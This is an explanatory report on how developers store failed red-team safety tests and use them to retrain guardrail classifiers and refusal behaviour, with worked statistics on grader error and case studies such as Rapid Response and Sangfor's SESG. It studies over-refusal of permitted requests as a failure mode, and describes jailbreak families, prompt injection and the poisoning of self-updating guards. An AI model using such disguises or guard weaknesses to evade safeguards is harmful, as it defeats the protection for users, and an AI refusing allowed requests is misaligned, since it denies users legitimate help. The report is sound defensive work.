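# Training guardrails on failed safety tests: how adversarial test failures inform refusal tuning, and how to keep tests held out

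## What a failed safety test records and how it can be used

Developers test large language models through red teaming, in which staff, contractors and automated tools write prompts meant to draw out behaviour that the developer's policy forbids, such as help with fraud or weapons. When a prompt succeeds, the developer has the prompt and the model's bad reply, and must decide what to do with them.

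A developer who wants to keep the case stores it as a fixture, consisting of a prompt or conversation, the expected behaviour, and a rule for grading the result. A regression suite is a library of fixtures that the developer reruns after every change to catch both returning and new failures. The idea comes from software engineering, where a repaired bug becomes a test that later versions must pass. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) gives three reasons why it fits language models less well: correctness means something different for free text, small changes of wording alter the result, and the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs.

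The reruns matter because newer models are not always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness rose markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then mostly fell back at the next point release. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) reports that tests aimed at particular areas of risk exposed regressions that aggregate metrics missed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite, built partly from earlier failures, that runs whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval system changes. The suite checks for weakened refusals and similar breaches rather than identical wording, which a model can't be expected to reproduce. These practices are not yet settled, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists safety regression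 testing among the field's open problems.

A developer can respond to a failure by changing a guardrail classifier or the model's refusal training. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Llama Guard, from 2023, with pioneering the use of fine-tuned language models as guardrail classifiers. Refusal training fine-tunes the answering model itself to decline harmful requests, so it alters the same weights that produce every other answer.

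### One fixture, field by field

This record is invented, but the fields are typical.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | A three-turn conversation in which the user sets up a story, then asks a character in it for a phishing email to a bank's customers |
| Policy clause | Fraud: the model does not write deceptive messages ready for use |
| Expected behaviour | Decline to write the email; advice on recognising phishing is fine |
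| Grader | A language model with a written rubric; the fixture fails if the reply contains a usable email |
| Attack family | Role-play |
| Source | Internal red team |
| Date | 14 May 2026, with the model version and settings |

The prompt field has to hold more than the last message. Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026), a software vendor's guide that is useful here only as an example of current practice, advises keeping the input exactly as the tester submitted it, including the conversation history and any retrieved documents or tool results. It also advises keeping the unsafe reply as evidence. Without this record, an engineer who wasn't present for the original test may not be able to reproduce the failure.

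A fixture without a sound policy clause can be worse than no fixture. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another research group had written to match the usage policies of large providers. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A model that answers those two has not failed, and a developer who trained on them as failures would teach it to refuse requests the policy allows.

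Recording the attack family, the group of attacks that share one underlying technique, shows whether failures cluster. The record also includes the date and system version because a result may not hold for the next version.

### Two directions of failure, and how to count them

A system can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Red teams look for the first kind of failure, so a suite made only from their findings doesn't test for the second, and a model that refused everything would pass. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found a mild version of this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They compared four types of model at Anthropic, and the hardest to attack was one that drafted sixteen replies and offered only the least harmful. They had the impression that it stayed harmless largely by being evasive.

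The remedy is to also store benign counterparts, which are harmless prompts that resemble an attack in topic or form and should get an answer. For the phishing fixture, one might be a customer asking how to tell whether an email really came from the bank. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to count both missed violations and wrongful blocks. It proves that when no algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem rules out the assumption that blocking more is always safer, though it doesn't give an error rate for any actual guardrail.

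Attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, covers only harmful requests answered. To count both errors, researchers borrow measures from classification. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automated grader with human labels over 5,000 decisions, each of them one response checked against one category of harm. Its published totals give these counts:

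| | Grader: harmful | Grader: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human: harmful | 70 | 76 | 146 |
| Human: harmless | 233 | 4,621 | 4,854 |

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the grader caught: 70/146, or 47.9%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flagged: 233/4,854, or 4.8%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that were right: 70/303, or 23.1%.
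- F1 combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.31.

Plain accuracy is 93.8%, but a grader that called everything harmless would score 97.1%. The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail classifier, where each false positive blocks a user's harmless request.

Precision also depends on how common harm is in the sample. With the same two error rates, this grader's precision would be 91% if half the sample were harmful. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports 94.4% for its own grader, but its counts imply that about seven in ten of the 270 checked responses were harmful, so the two graders differ less than their precision figures suggest. A suite run against a well-defended model has few real failures and many harmless responses that the grader could wrongly flag, so its precision would be closer to the figure in the table.

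### Confirming that the failure is real

In the table, 233 of the grader's 303 flags were wrong. A developer who trained on every flagged reply would mostly be correcting replies that were fine.

Grader errors distort the totals too. Write α for the true attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for single attempts, the rate a grader will report on average is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

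where TPR and FPR are the grader's true and false positive rates. Putting in the table's figures, a true rate of 2.9% shows up as 6.1%. A perfect fix, with α at zero, would still show up as 4.8%. Nor does it help to use the same grader before and after a change if its errors shift with the model's style of reply. In one of their worked examples, two systems both truly fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

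The choice of grader can change the measured success rate of an attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight graders over the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. Their human annotator counted 48 successes, or 4.6%, while the graders' figures for the individual models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A simple search for refusal phrases missed 7 of the 48 and added 27 false ones. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 and added 45, partly because it scores the response alone and flags refusals that mention bombs. A language model with explicit criteria came closest to the annotator's labels, which reflect one person's reading of a written guideline. The eight graders agreed on 928 responses, and the 112 they split on contained 39 of the 48 successes, so a developer could have human reviewers start with those 112.

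Other graders mistake replies with no content for harmful ones. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one grader gave replies that cheerfully agreed to help and then stopped an average harmfulness score of 0.961 on a scale of 0 to 1, although it had been instructed to treat such replies as harmless. Reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that model graders were fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but unreliable on financial advice.

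Human reviewers also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the success of 1,000 red-team attacks, and agreement was a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Reducing the five-point rating to yes or no raised it to 0.49. A narrow question with a written criterion probably does better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a human who had not seen the grader's labels marked whether each of 185 responses gave operationally useful harmful content, and the human and the grader agreed at 0.86. A check of that size takes little work, and it seems the least a developer should do before using a grader's verdicts as training data.

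Test results also vary because the model usually picks its words with some randomness. If a fixture fails 20% of the time, five runs will show at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. All five runs will pass about a third of the time, so a developer could apply a useless fix and think it had worked. Fourteen runs are needed to raise the chance of seeing a failure above 95%.

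*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much a model's responses to the same harmful request vary between runs. It tested four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) on 876 requests, running each request 20 times at various levels of randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or compliance). For one Llama model, a single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Some of the variation came from the grader. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the grader labelled those replies inconsistently for 9 of the requests. The requests did not use attack techniques, and larger models may behave differently.

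Larsen recommends more runs, from three at low randomness to ten when pooling across settings, with a majority vote. The vote shows what the model usually does, but it can hide occasional failures. A fixture that fails one time in five would pass a majority vote of five runs about 94% of the time, while an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Recording the count, such as three failures in fifteen runs, keeps those failures visible.

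The number of tries then has to stay the same before and after a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a developer can greatly change the attack success rate just by changing how many tries count as one attempt. To compare versions of a system, *RADE* (2026) suggests tracking the share of requests whose outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, differs from one version to the next, but warns that a changed outcome may be an improvement. The change may also be due to chance, since two single runs of an unchanged model on the 20% fixture will disagree 32% of the time.

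### What a confirmed failure is good for

A developer can train on a confirmed failure, use it as a pattern for synthetic training data, study it to find an underlying fault, or reserve it as a test. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), the earliest work of this kind in dialogue safety, combined training with testing and took its title and method from an exercise in secure programming. The researchers built a classifier for offensive messages, paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would pass as safe, retrained it on what the workers found, and had the workers try again. After three rounds of 1,000 messages, the workers' average score had dropped from 4.56 successes out of 5 to 1.6.

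They also split every round into training, validation and test portions, so they could test the retrained classifier on messages it had not been trained on. On the first round's test messages, it reached an F1 of 71.8 (out of 100), compared with 51.7 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. But on the Wikipedia comments used to train the original classifier, precision fell from 85% to 71% over the three rounds, which means more false alarms. The workers' score also rose back to 2.89 when they could place their messages inside a conversation.

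Two projects in 2022 extended the method to models that answer users. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier flagged about 18,000 of the replies as offensive. They fed the flagged cases back as examples for writing new questions, an early form of variant generation, in which a language model produces many new examples in the style of an observed attack. Their most aggressive setting drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", so generating many questions did not guarantee variety. They also found that one offensive joke occurred 546 times in the chatbot's training text, which suggested deleting it there. Ganguli and colleagues gathered 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, who chose the more harmful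 of two replies at each turn. The researchers used some of those choices to train a model that scores replies for harm, then used its scores to train the answering model.

After a model is trained on a failed test prompt, passing that test no longer shows whether the model learned the general lesson or only that prompt. Training on synthetic variants of the prompt also makes the test less reliable, because the variants contain much of the same information.

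Even a failed test that has been kept out of training is an awkward measure of progress. Dinan and colleagues report that their original classifier scores exactly zero on the adversarial messages, by design, because the workers kept only messages that got past it. A suite built from one model's failures gives that model the same artificially low starting score. Results also vary between runs, so some of the later improvement is luck. A test that fails one time in five can be added to the suite after a failed run, then pass the next single run 80% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything.

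## The case for retraining a guardrail classifier on every confirmed failure

The argument for retraining on failures starts from the poor record of defences meant to last. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that people have publicly broken state-of-the-art defences within hours of release, and that computer vision researchers have made little progress on the same problem in a decade. They argue that if some attacks will always get through, a developer should watch for them after release and use a few examples to block the whole attack family before many people can exploit it.

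A separate classifier suits this plan because a developer can change it quickly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a large answering model is so expensive that its safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks, whereas a developer can retrain a small classifier every week. They also trained a classifier on one month of prompts from early 2023 and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

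### One example and a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues' team, which included researchers at Anthropic and New York University, tested the plan on three answering models: GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In front of each they placed the guardrail classifier Llama Guard 2, which screened the prompts. They used six attack families, including encoded requests, requests hidden inside another task, and conversations that escalate over several turns. The method has four steps:

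1. The researchers take one successful attack from each family.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind that attack, then writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else harmful. It makes 1,000 attempts per family. This is variant generation, which the paper calls proliferation.
3. The researchers fine-tune the classifier on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of questions that people put to ChatGPT.
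4. They adjust the score at which the classifier blocks a prompt, so that the system refuses as often as it did before the fine-tuning.

Without the fourth step, the classifier could stop more attacks just by blocking more of everything.

The researchers then ran new attacks from the same six families, aimed at harmful goals that had not appeared in training. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on average. They also tested altered versions, such as a different encoding or a longer prompt, to imitate an attacker adjusting a method that has stopped working. The success rate of those attacks fell by 93.6%. With these reductions, an attack that used to work half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in its old form and 3.2% of the time in an altered one. The altered versions still belong to the six families, so the 93.6% reduction can't be assumed to hold for a new family.

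Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks from the old and altered sets combined succeeded. With 1,000 variants per family, about 1.3% did. The training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the variety of the examples. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently. The team also tried four cheaper defences, including text-matching patterns written by a language model, which worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the altered ones.

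Variant generation can also produce bad training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many of their variants strayed from the original. In one case, an attack meant to obtain bomb-making instructions became a question about how to build an emergency warning signal from household items. The method would label this harmless question as an attack. Their results suggest that a classifier can tolerate some such errors, at least when the test contains few harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

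In other conditions, wrong labels can become a serious problem. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Apple that returns a classifier's mistakes to its training data. A second model, the generator, was rewarded for writing examples that the classifier found difficult. Because a wrong label makes any example difficult, the generator began to produce safe prompts labelled as unsafe and the reverse. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, the classifier's F1 was 0.686 before training on any generated examples and 0.470 after two rounds with the rewarded generator. F1 had already dropped to 0.572 with a generator that had no such reward, so the reward doesn't account for the whole loss. A developer who generates variants needs to check their labels before training on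 them.

Peng and colleagues report only a small rise in refusals of harmless prompts, but their test was easy. They measured refusals on WildChat, the same collection that supplied the harmless training prompts, and they suspect the classifier had partly adapted to it. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it would contain few benign counterparts to harmful prompts.

### Somebody has to notice the failure

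The method also assumes that the developer detects successful attacks afterwards. Peng and colleagues suppose that a check too slow to run during a conversation can recognise a harmful reply later. In their benchmark, a large language model does this check, and they treat its classifications as correct. A real developer has no guarantee that the check is correct, and any attack that goes unnoticed is left out of the training data.

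Piet and colleagues built a tool for finding these attacks. When a reply looks harmful, the tool separates the disguise in the prompt from the request itself, then tries the same disguise with ten other harmful requests. If the disguise draws at least five different kinds of harmful reply, the tool reports a new attack. It found 95.9% of the successful attacks in the researchers' data, with a false positive rate of 1%. On two types of automatically generated attack absent from that data, it found 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the team's regularly retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%. The researchers argue that the tool will soon catch a widely used disguise even if it misses it once, but that is less reassuring for an attack that one person uses privately.

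Some harm will have happened by the time anyone notices an attack, so Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single reply could cause substantial harm. It works better when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, or when people try a new attack on minor requests before serious ones. Paying outsiders to report attacks also helps if they find the same methods as malicious users before those users do.

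### A round of retraining at Sangfor

The fullest account of the approach in commercial use is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG) system at Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen. SESG has been the company's main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026. Sangfor sells the guardrail and employs some of the authors, so the results need more scrutiny than an outside evaluation would. The team has released nine test sets, which lets others check part of the work.

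A round of retraining begins with a threat that the current classifier handles badly. It may be an old kind of harmful request in a new disguise, or an ordinary-looking request on a subject absent from the training data. The company's security team gathers new disguises from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and online forums. Customers report most of the missing subjects, as when a bank finds that requests for help with gambling are getting through. An automatic search also looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and sends a cluster to reviewers once it contains at least 30 conversations.

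A reviewer decides whether the threat is real. The security team then collects at least 30 examples and writes down what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For gambling, it should block coaching someone to bet but allow analysing gambling for a regulator.

Language models use this evidence to generate about 4,000 training records, half harmful and half harmless. When the subject is new, each harmless record is a counterpart to a harmful one on the same subject. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to block any mention of gambling. When the disguise is new, the system derives rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to harmful and harmless requests that the company has already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its label, so the classifier sees the disguise on both kinds of request and has to judge the request underneath. Another model checks each label against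 the written boundary and returns faulty records for rewriting.

The system then sets how many of the remaining records to keep, because training only on the classifier's mistakes would mean training mostly on one label. A classifier facing a new threat tends to err in one direction. On gambling, Sangfor's March version caught 43% of harmful prompts and flagged 18% of harmless ones. On role-play, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones.

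To find the mistakes, the system runs the current classifier eight times on each record. A record counts as difficult if the classifier gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every difficult record. For each label, harmful or harmless, the number of easy records it keeps is

min(ρ × H, E),

where H and E are the numbers of difficult and easy records with that label. The rate ρ is 0.5 for the label that the classifier handles better and 0.25 for the label that it handles worse. In the gambling round, the paper's totals imply about 1,520 difficult harmful records and 560 difficult harmless ones. The rule adds 380 easy harmful records and 280 easy harmless ones, making 2,740.

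Next, the system trains a new classifier from the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on everything it has kept from every round. This guards against forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new ones. It also lets the company discard a bad round completely, because each new version doesn't start from the last one's weights.

Release depends on the new classifier's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new training data. If it scores at least 95, and its score on any earlier threat hasn't dropped by more than 5 points since the previous version, it goes into service. In all other cases, the classifier goes through a corrective stage of reinforcement learning and another test. After two failures, the security team takes over.

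### What the retraining achieved

Ming and colleagues give scores for six threats, one for each round from April to June 2026.

| New threat | Test cases | F1 of the March version | F1 after the threat's own round | F1 after round six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 1,937 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 3,829 | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 184 | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
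| Help with gambling | 756 | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 1,903 | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 910 | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The gains lasted, with the classifier's score on each threat falling by no more than about a point between that threat's own round and the sixth. Over the same period, it improved slightly on five of six general safety benchmarks and lost a quarter of a point on the other. The starting scores exaggerate the improvement, though, because the test sets consisted of attacks the guardrail had let through and harmless traffic it had wrongly flagged, according to the paper's appendix.

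A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, and about two of those hours are human work. The security team's older process of labelling and retraining by hand took 40 to 90 hours. These times start when a reviewer takes up the threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed. Over the two months, 15 threats needed a fix and SESG closed 14, about twice the rate the team had managed by hand. It failed on an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training), because the models that write its training data are weak in such languages. A threat counted as closed when the classifier passed the company's own gate, and the paper gives scores for only six of the 14.

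Ming and colleagues also tested the rule for choosing records. They retrained the classifier for two of the threats on the full batch, on the difficult records alone, and with the two rates swapped. Their percentages convert to these numbers of errors:

| Training records | Gambling: attacks missed (of 357) | Gambling: harmless prompts flagged (of 399) | Role-play: attacks missed (of 1,260) | Role-play: harmless prompts flagged (of 643) |
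| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 205 | 71 | 33 | 430 |
| Full batch of 4,000 | 11 | 8 | 30 | 9 |
| Difficult records only | 36 | 35 | 134 | 20 |
| Rates swapped | 12 | 32 | 59 | 9 |
| SESG's rule | 4 | 6 | 29 | 11 |

Training on the difficult records alone was clearly worse than training on the full batch. The paper reports a loss of eight to nine points of F1 for both threats, but its role-play figure looks like a misprint. The reported F1, 89.37, is identical to the recall, while the error counts imply an F1 of about 93.6, so the true loss was probably closer to five points.

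Swapping the rates worsened results in the way Ming and colleagues predicted. The gambling classifier flagged many more harmless prompts, and the role-play classifier missed twice as many attacks. However, the rule had only a small advantage over training on the full batch, with nine fewer errors on gambling and one more on role-play. The paper reports no repeat runs, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The rule's main benefit is getting similar results from a little over half to two-thirds of the new records. Using fewer records matters for a company that retrains on its whole collection every time, but a developer running fewer rounds could keep the full batch and lose very little.

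### What the release gate lets through

The paper appears to report results on the same test sets that decide release. It describes no separate validation set. The corrective stage raised the classical-Chinese score from 92.65 to 96.65, past the level needed for release, and 96.65 is also the score in the main results. If so, a classifier had to score at least 95 on a set before its result could appear as a success, so the high scores partly reflect the release requirement.

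The resulting bias is probably small here. Only two rounds needed a second attempt, and each raised the score by four or five points on about 1,900 cases, which is too much to attribute to chance. But each further decision based on the same cases would make the scores less reliable as estimates of performance on new cases.

Three further test sets provide better evidence. The team built them from published attacks that use the same three kinds of disguise, and the gate doesn't use them as the paper describes it. Because they contain only harmful prompts, precision is always perfect and F1 overstates performance. Recall, calculated from the F1 scores, rose from about 60%, 70% and 56% for the March version to 89%, 94% and 86% after round six. That is a large improvement on attacks from outside the company's own traffic, though the classifier still missed up to one in seven. These sets can't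 show whether it also blocked more harmless prompts.

The gate has two weaknesses. First, it compares each version only with the one before, so the score for a threat could fall four points every round without blocking a release. That didn't happen in these six rounds, but a fixed minimum score for every old threat would prevent it. Second, a classifier can have a good F1 despite many false alarms. On the role-play set, a classifier that caught every attack could flag 132 of the 643 harmless prompts, about a fifth, and still score 95. The actual classifier flagged 11. A safer gate would limit each type of error separately. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk abstract, describes a gate that releases a retrained model only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set limit, but it gives no results.

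### Updating without a person in the loop

Sangfor's reviewers confirm every threat before retraining begins. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a system without such reviewers. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had built a customer-service assistant on a language model. Their classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It measures how far each prompt lies from its training data, treats distant prompts as possible new attacks, and updates itself on them one at a time.

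For each of ten attack types, the researchers used about half the prompts for updates and reserved 50 for testing. The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. The slowest attack type took 38 updates.

All the updates used attack prompts, so a classifier that had learned to block everything would have done as well on the detection tests as one that had learned to recognise the attack. The researchers also tested the classifier on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. When they updated all of its weights, it detected every attack, but its F1 on the ordinary prompts was 0.800, slightly below the 0.803 it would have scored by flagging every prompt. When they froze the original weights and trained a small number of added ones (LoRA), the F1 was 0.852 and barely changed during the updates, but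 this is still only a little better than flagging everything. SESG's harmless records in the new disguise address this problem, because a classifier that blocked the disguise itself would get them all wrong.

Yang and colleagues also updated a single classifier on all ten attack types in turn and report that it did not forget the earlier ones. Their test doesn't clearly show this, because it seems to score each attack type just after the updates on that type, before later updates could cause forgetting. To measure forgetting, they would need to test the first attack type again after the updates on the tenth.

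Replacing reviewers with a search for unusual prompts creates its own errors. In the researchers' test, about half of the prompts were attacks, as were 96.8% of the prompts the search flagged. Those figures imply that the search also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If only 1% of real traffic were attacks, nearly four in five flagged prompts would be ordinary, and a system trained on all of them as attacks would learn to block harmless users.

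The search can also miss new harms that look ordinary. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, and it never updated on dangerous safety advice or false claims about territory, because the wording didn't seem unusual. Its F1 on the territory claims was 18.80. This is a vendor's test of a rival method, but the result follows from how the method works.

Piet and colleagues' self-updating classifier retrains every week without looking for unusual prompts. People label the first month of data. After that, the classifier labels each week's prompts itself, adds them to its earlier data, and retrains on the whole collection. Over ten months it caught 99.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for a classifier that stopped learning after the first month. Retraining on human labels every week also gave 99.7%, so the weekly human labels added nothing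 measurable in this setting.

That result depends on attacks changing gradually and on having enough labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week, the self-updating version caught 97.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while the version with human labels caught 99.8%. Retraining monthly from the same week of labels lowered the self-updating version's detection rate to 95.6%, almost exactly the rate with no retraining. The data may also make change look more gradual than it is. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks combined different harmful requests with 76 templates that had appeared on a public website. The same templates therefore recur from week to week, which suits self-labelling, but attacks on a commercial system may repeat less.

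Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the prompts that the classifier was least sure about. When retrained on the most uncertain half, the classifier caught 97.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 99.8% when retrained on all the data and 98.0% with no retraining. Sangfor found the same thing when it kept only difficult records, although its labels came from a more careful process. So a developer who retrains on every confirmed failure should add the failures to a full training set that also contains cases the classifier already gets right. A small update on the failures alone takes less computing time, but on this evidence it can leave the classifier no better than before.

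### Poisoned feedback

If a classifier is retrained on user traffic, a hostile user who knows this could send prompts meant to make the next version block a harmless subject or accept a disguised attack. Security researchers call this poisoning. Training a classifier on its own labels can also poison it by accident, when it learns from one mistake and then makes more like it.

The success of Piet and colleagues' classifier shows that accidental poisoning can stay under control when attacks change slowly. It isn't evidence about deliberate poisoning, because the researchers assume that attackers either don't know about the classifier or don't design their prompts to get around it. Peng and colleagues have a related concern about adaptive attackers, who change their methods after meeting the current defence. They warn that an attacker who knew how a particular rapid-response system worked might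 design attacks to exploit it, and they call for more research.

Variant generation makes a poisoned example more damaging. In *Rapid Response*, a single mislabelled attack could lead to 1,000 mislabelled variants.

Ming and colleagues rely on human confirmation to guard against this. They say they keep the step on purpose because it keeps the evidence clean and makes the system hard to poison, but they report no test in which anyone tried to poison it. There are still good reasons to expect the system to resist poisoning. A hostile user would have to get a whole set of misleading examples past a reviewer. When the threat is a new disguise, the company takes only the rewriting rules from users' prompts and draws the requests themselves from its own labelled collection. The gate would also stop a release that badly damaged performance on an earlier threat.

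Confirmation protects less well against a mistake in the written boundary, because the models that write the 4,000 records and the model that checks their labels all work from that boundary. If a reviewer puts the boundary in the wrong place, the records will contain the same mistake and the automatic check will approve them. Ganguli and colleagues found that reviewers' judgements differ. A developer could measure the protection by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the evidence that reviewers see and counting how many they approve.

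## The case for teaching the model itself to refuse what it failed on

Retraining a guardrail classifier leaves the answering model unchanged. The model would still give the harmful reply if the classifier missed the attack, or if there were no classifier.

People who run a model on their own hardware often have no classifier. The smallest model in Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) fits on a smartphone, and whoever installs it decides whether to run a classifier with it. Attackers can also sometimes get past a classifier. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that the filters in front of OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 27% of the same requests after a simple rewording. The rewording often defeated the models' own refusals too, so refusal training is better seen as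 a second layer of defence than as a replacement for a classifier.

The answering model also has access to the whole task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads during a task. A classifier that detects the hidden instruction can block the page, but the agent may then be unable to finish its work. The model itself can learn to ignore the instruction and continue the user's task.

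### Three ways to turn a failure into a training signal

In the phishing fixture from the first section, a user sets up a story and then asks one of its characters for a fraudulent email. Suppose the model wrote the email in three of fifteen runs and gave an acceptable reply in the other twelve.

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the prompt and a good reply. The prompt is the whole three-turn conversation. The good reply might continue the story without the text of the email and mention how a customer could recognise one. Training reduces the loss

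L = −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the good reply, and π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to that reply. The loss falls as the reply becomes more likely. The developer can copy the reply from one of the twelve acceptable runs or have a stronger model write it, as Microsoft did when it used GPT-4 to regenerate replies in public safety datasets. A stock sentence of refusal is cheaper, but it would also teach the model to abandon the story, which the policy allows.

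A preference pair uses the bad reply as well. The developer pairs an acceptable reply, y<sub>w</sub>, with one of the three phishing emails, y<sub>l</sub>. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss for such pairs, which developers usually call DPO:

L = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x)] ).

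- π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each ratio measures how much more or less likely a reply has become.
- β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to reduce the loss.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the acceptable reply 7.4 times as likely and the email one-twentieth as likely, the logarithms become about 2 and −3. The number inside σ is then 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update also drops, from 0.50 to 0.38, because DPO gives most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

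The formula comes from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues show that for the model that best meets this goal, the reward of any reply equals β log (π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the developer compares two replies to the same prompt, leaving the difference inside σ, so the developer doesn't need to build a separate reward model. But because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall even when the acceptable reply becomes less likely, if the email's probability falls faster. The developer therefore still has to rerun the fixture and read what the model now writes.

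Reinforcement learning needs no prepared reply. The model answers the prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, score each answer to a harmful prompt as 1 minus the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives it. They compare eight answers to a prompt at a time. If six answers to the phishing prompt were refusals that scored 0.98, and two contained the email and scored 0.10, the average would be 0.76. Training would make the six somewhat more likely and the two much less likely. If all eight scored the same, the model would learn nothing from them. A stored fixture's own rubric would probably grade answers better than a general moderation classifier, since the one Wan and colleagues tested missed most of the successful attacks.

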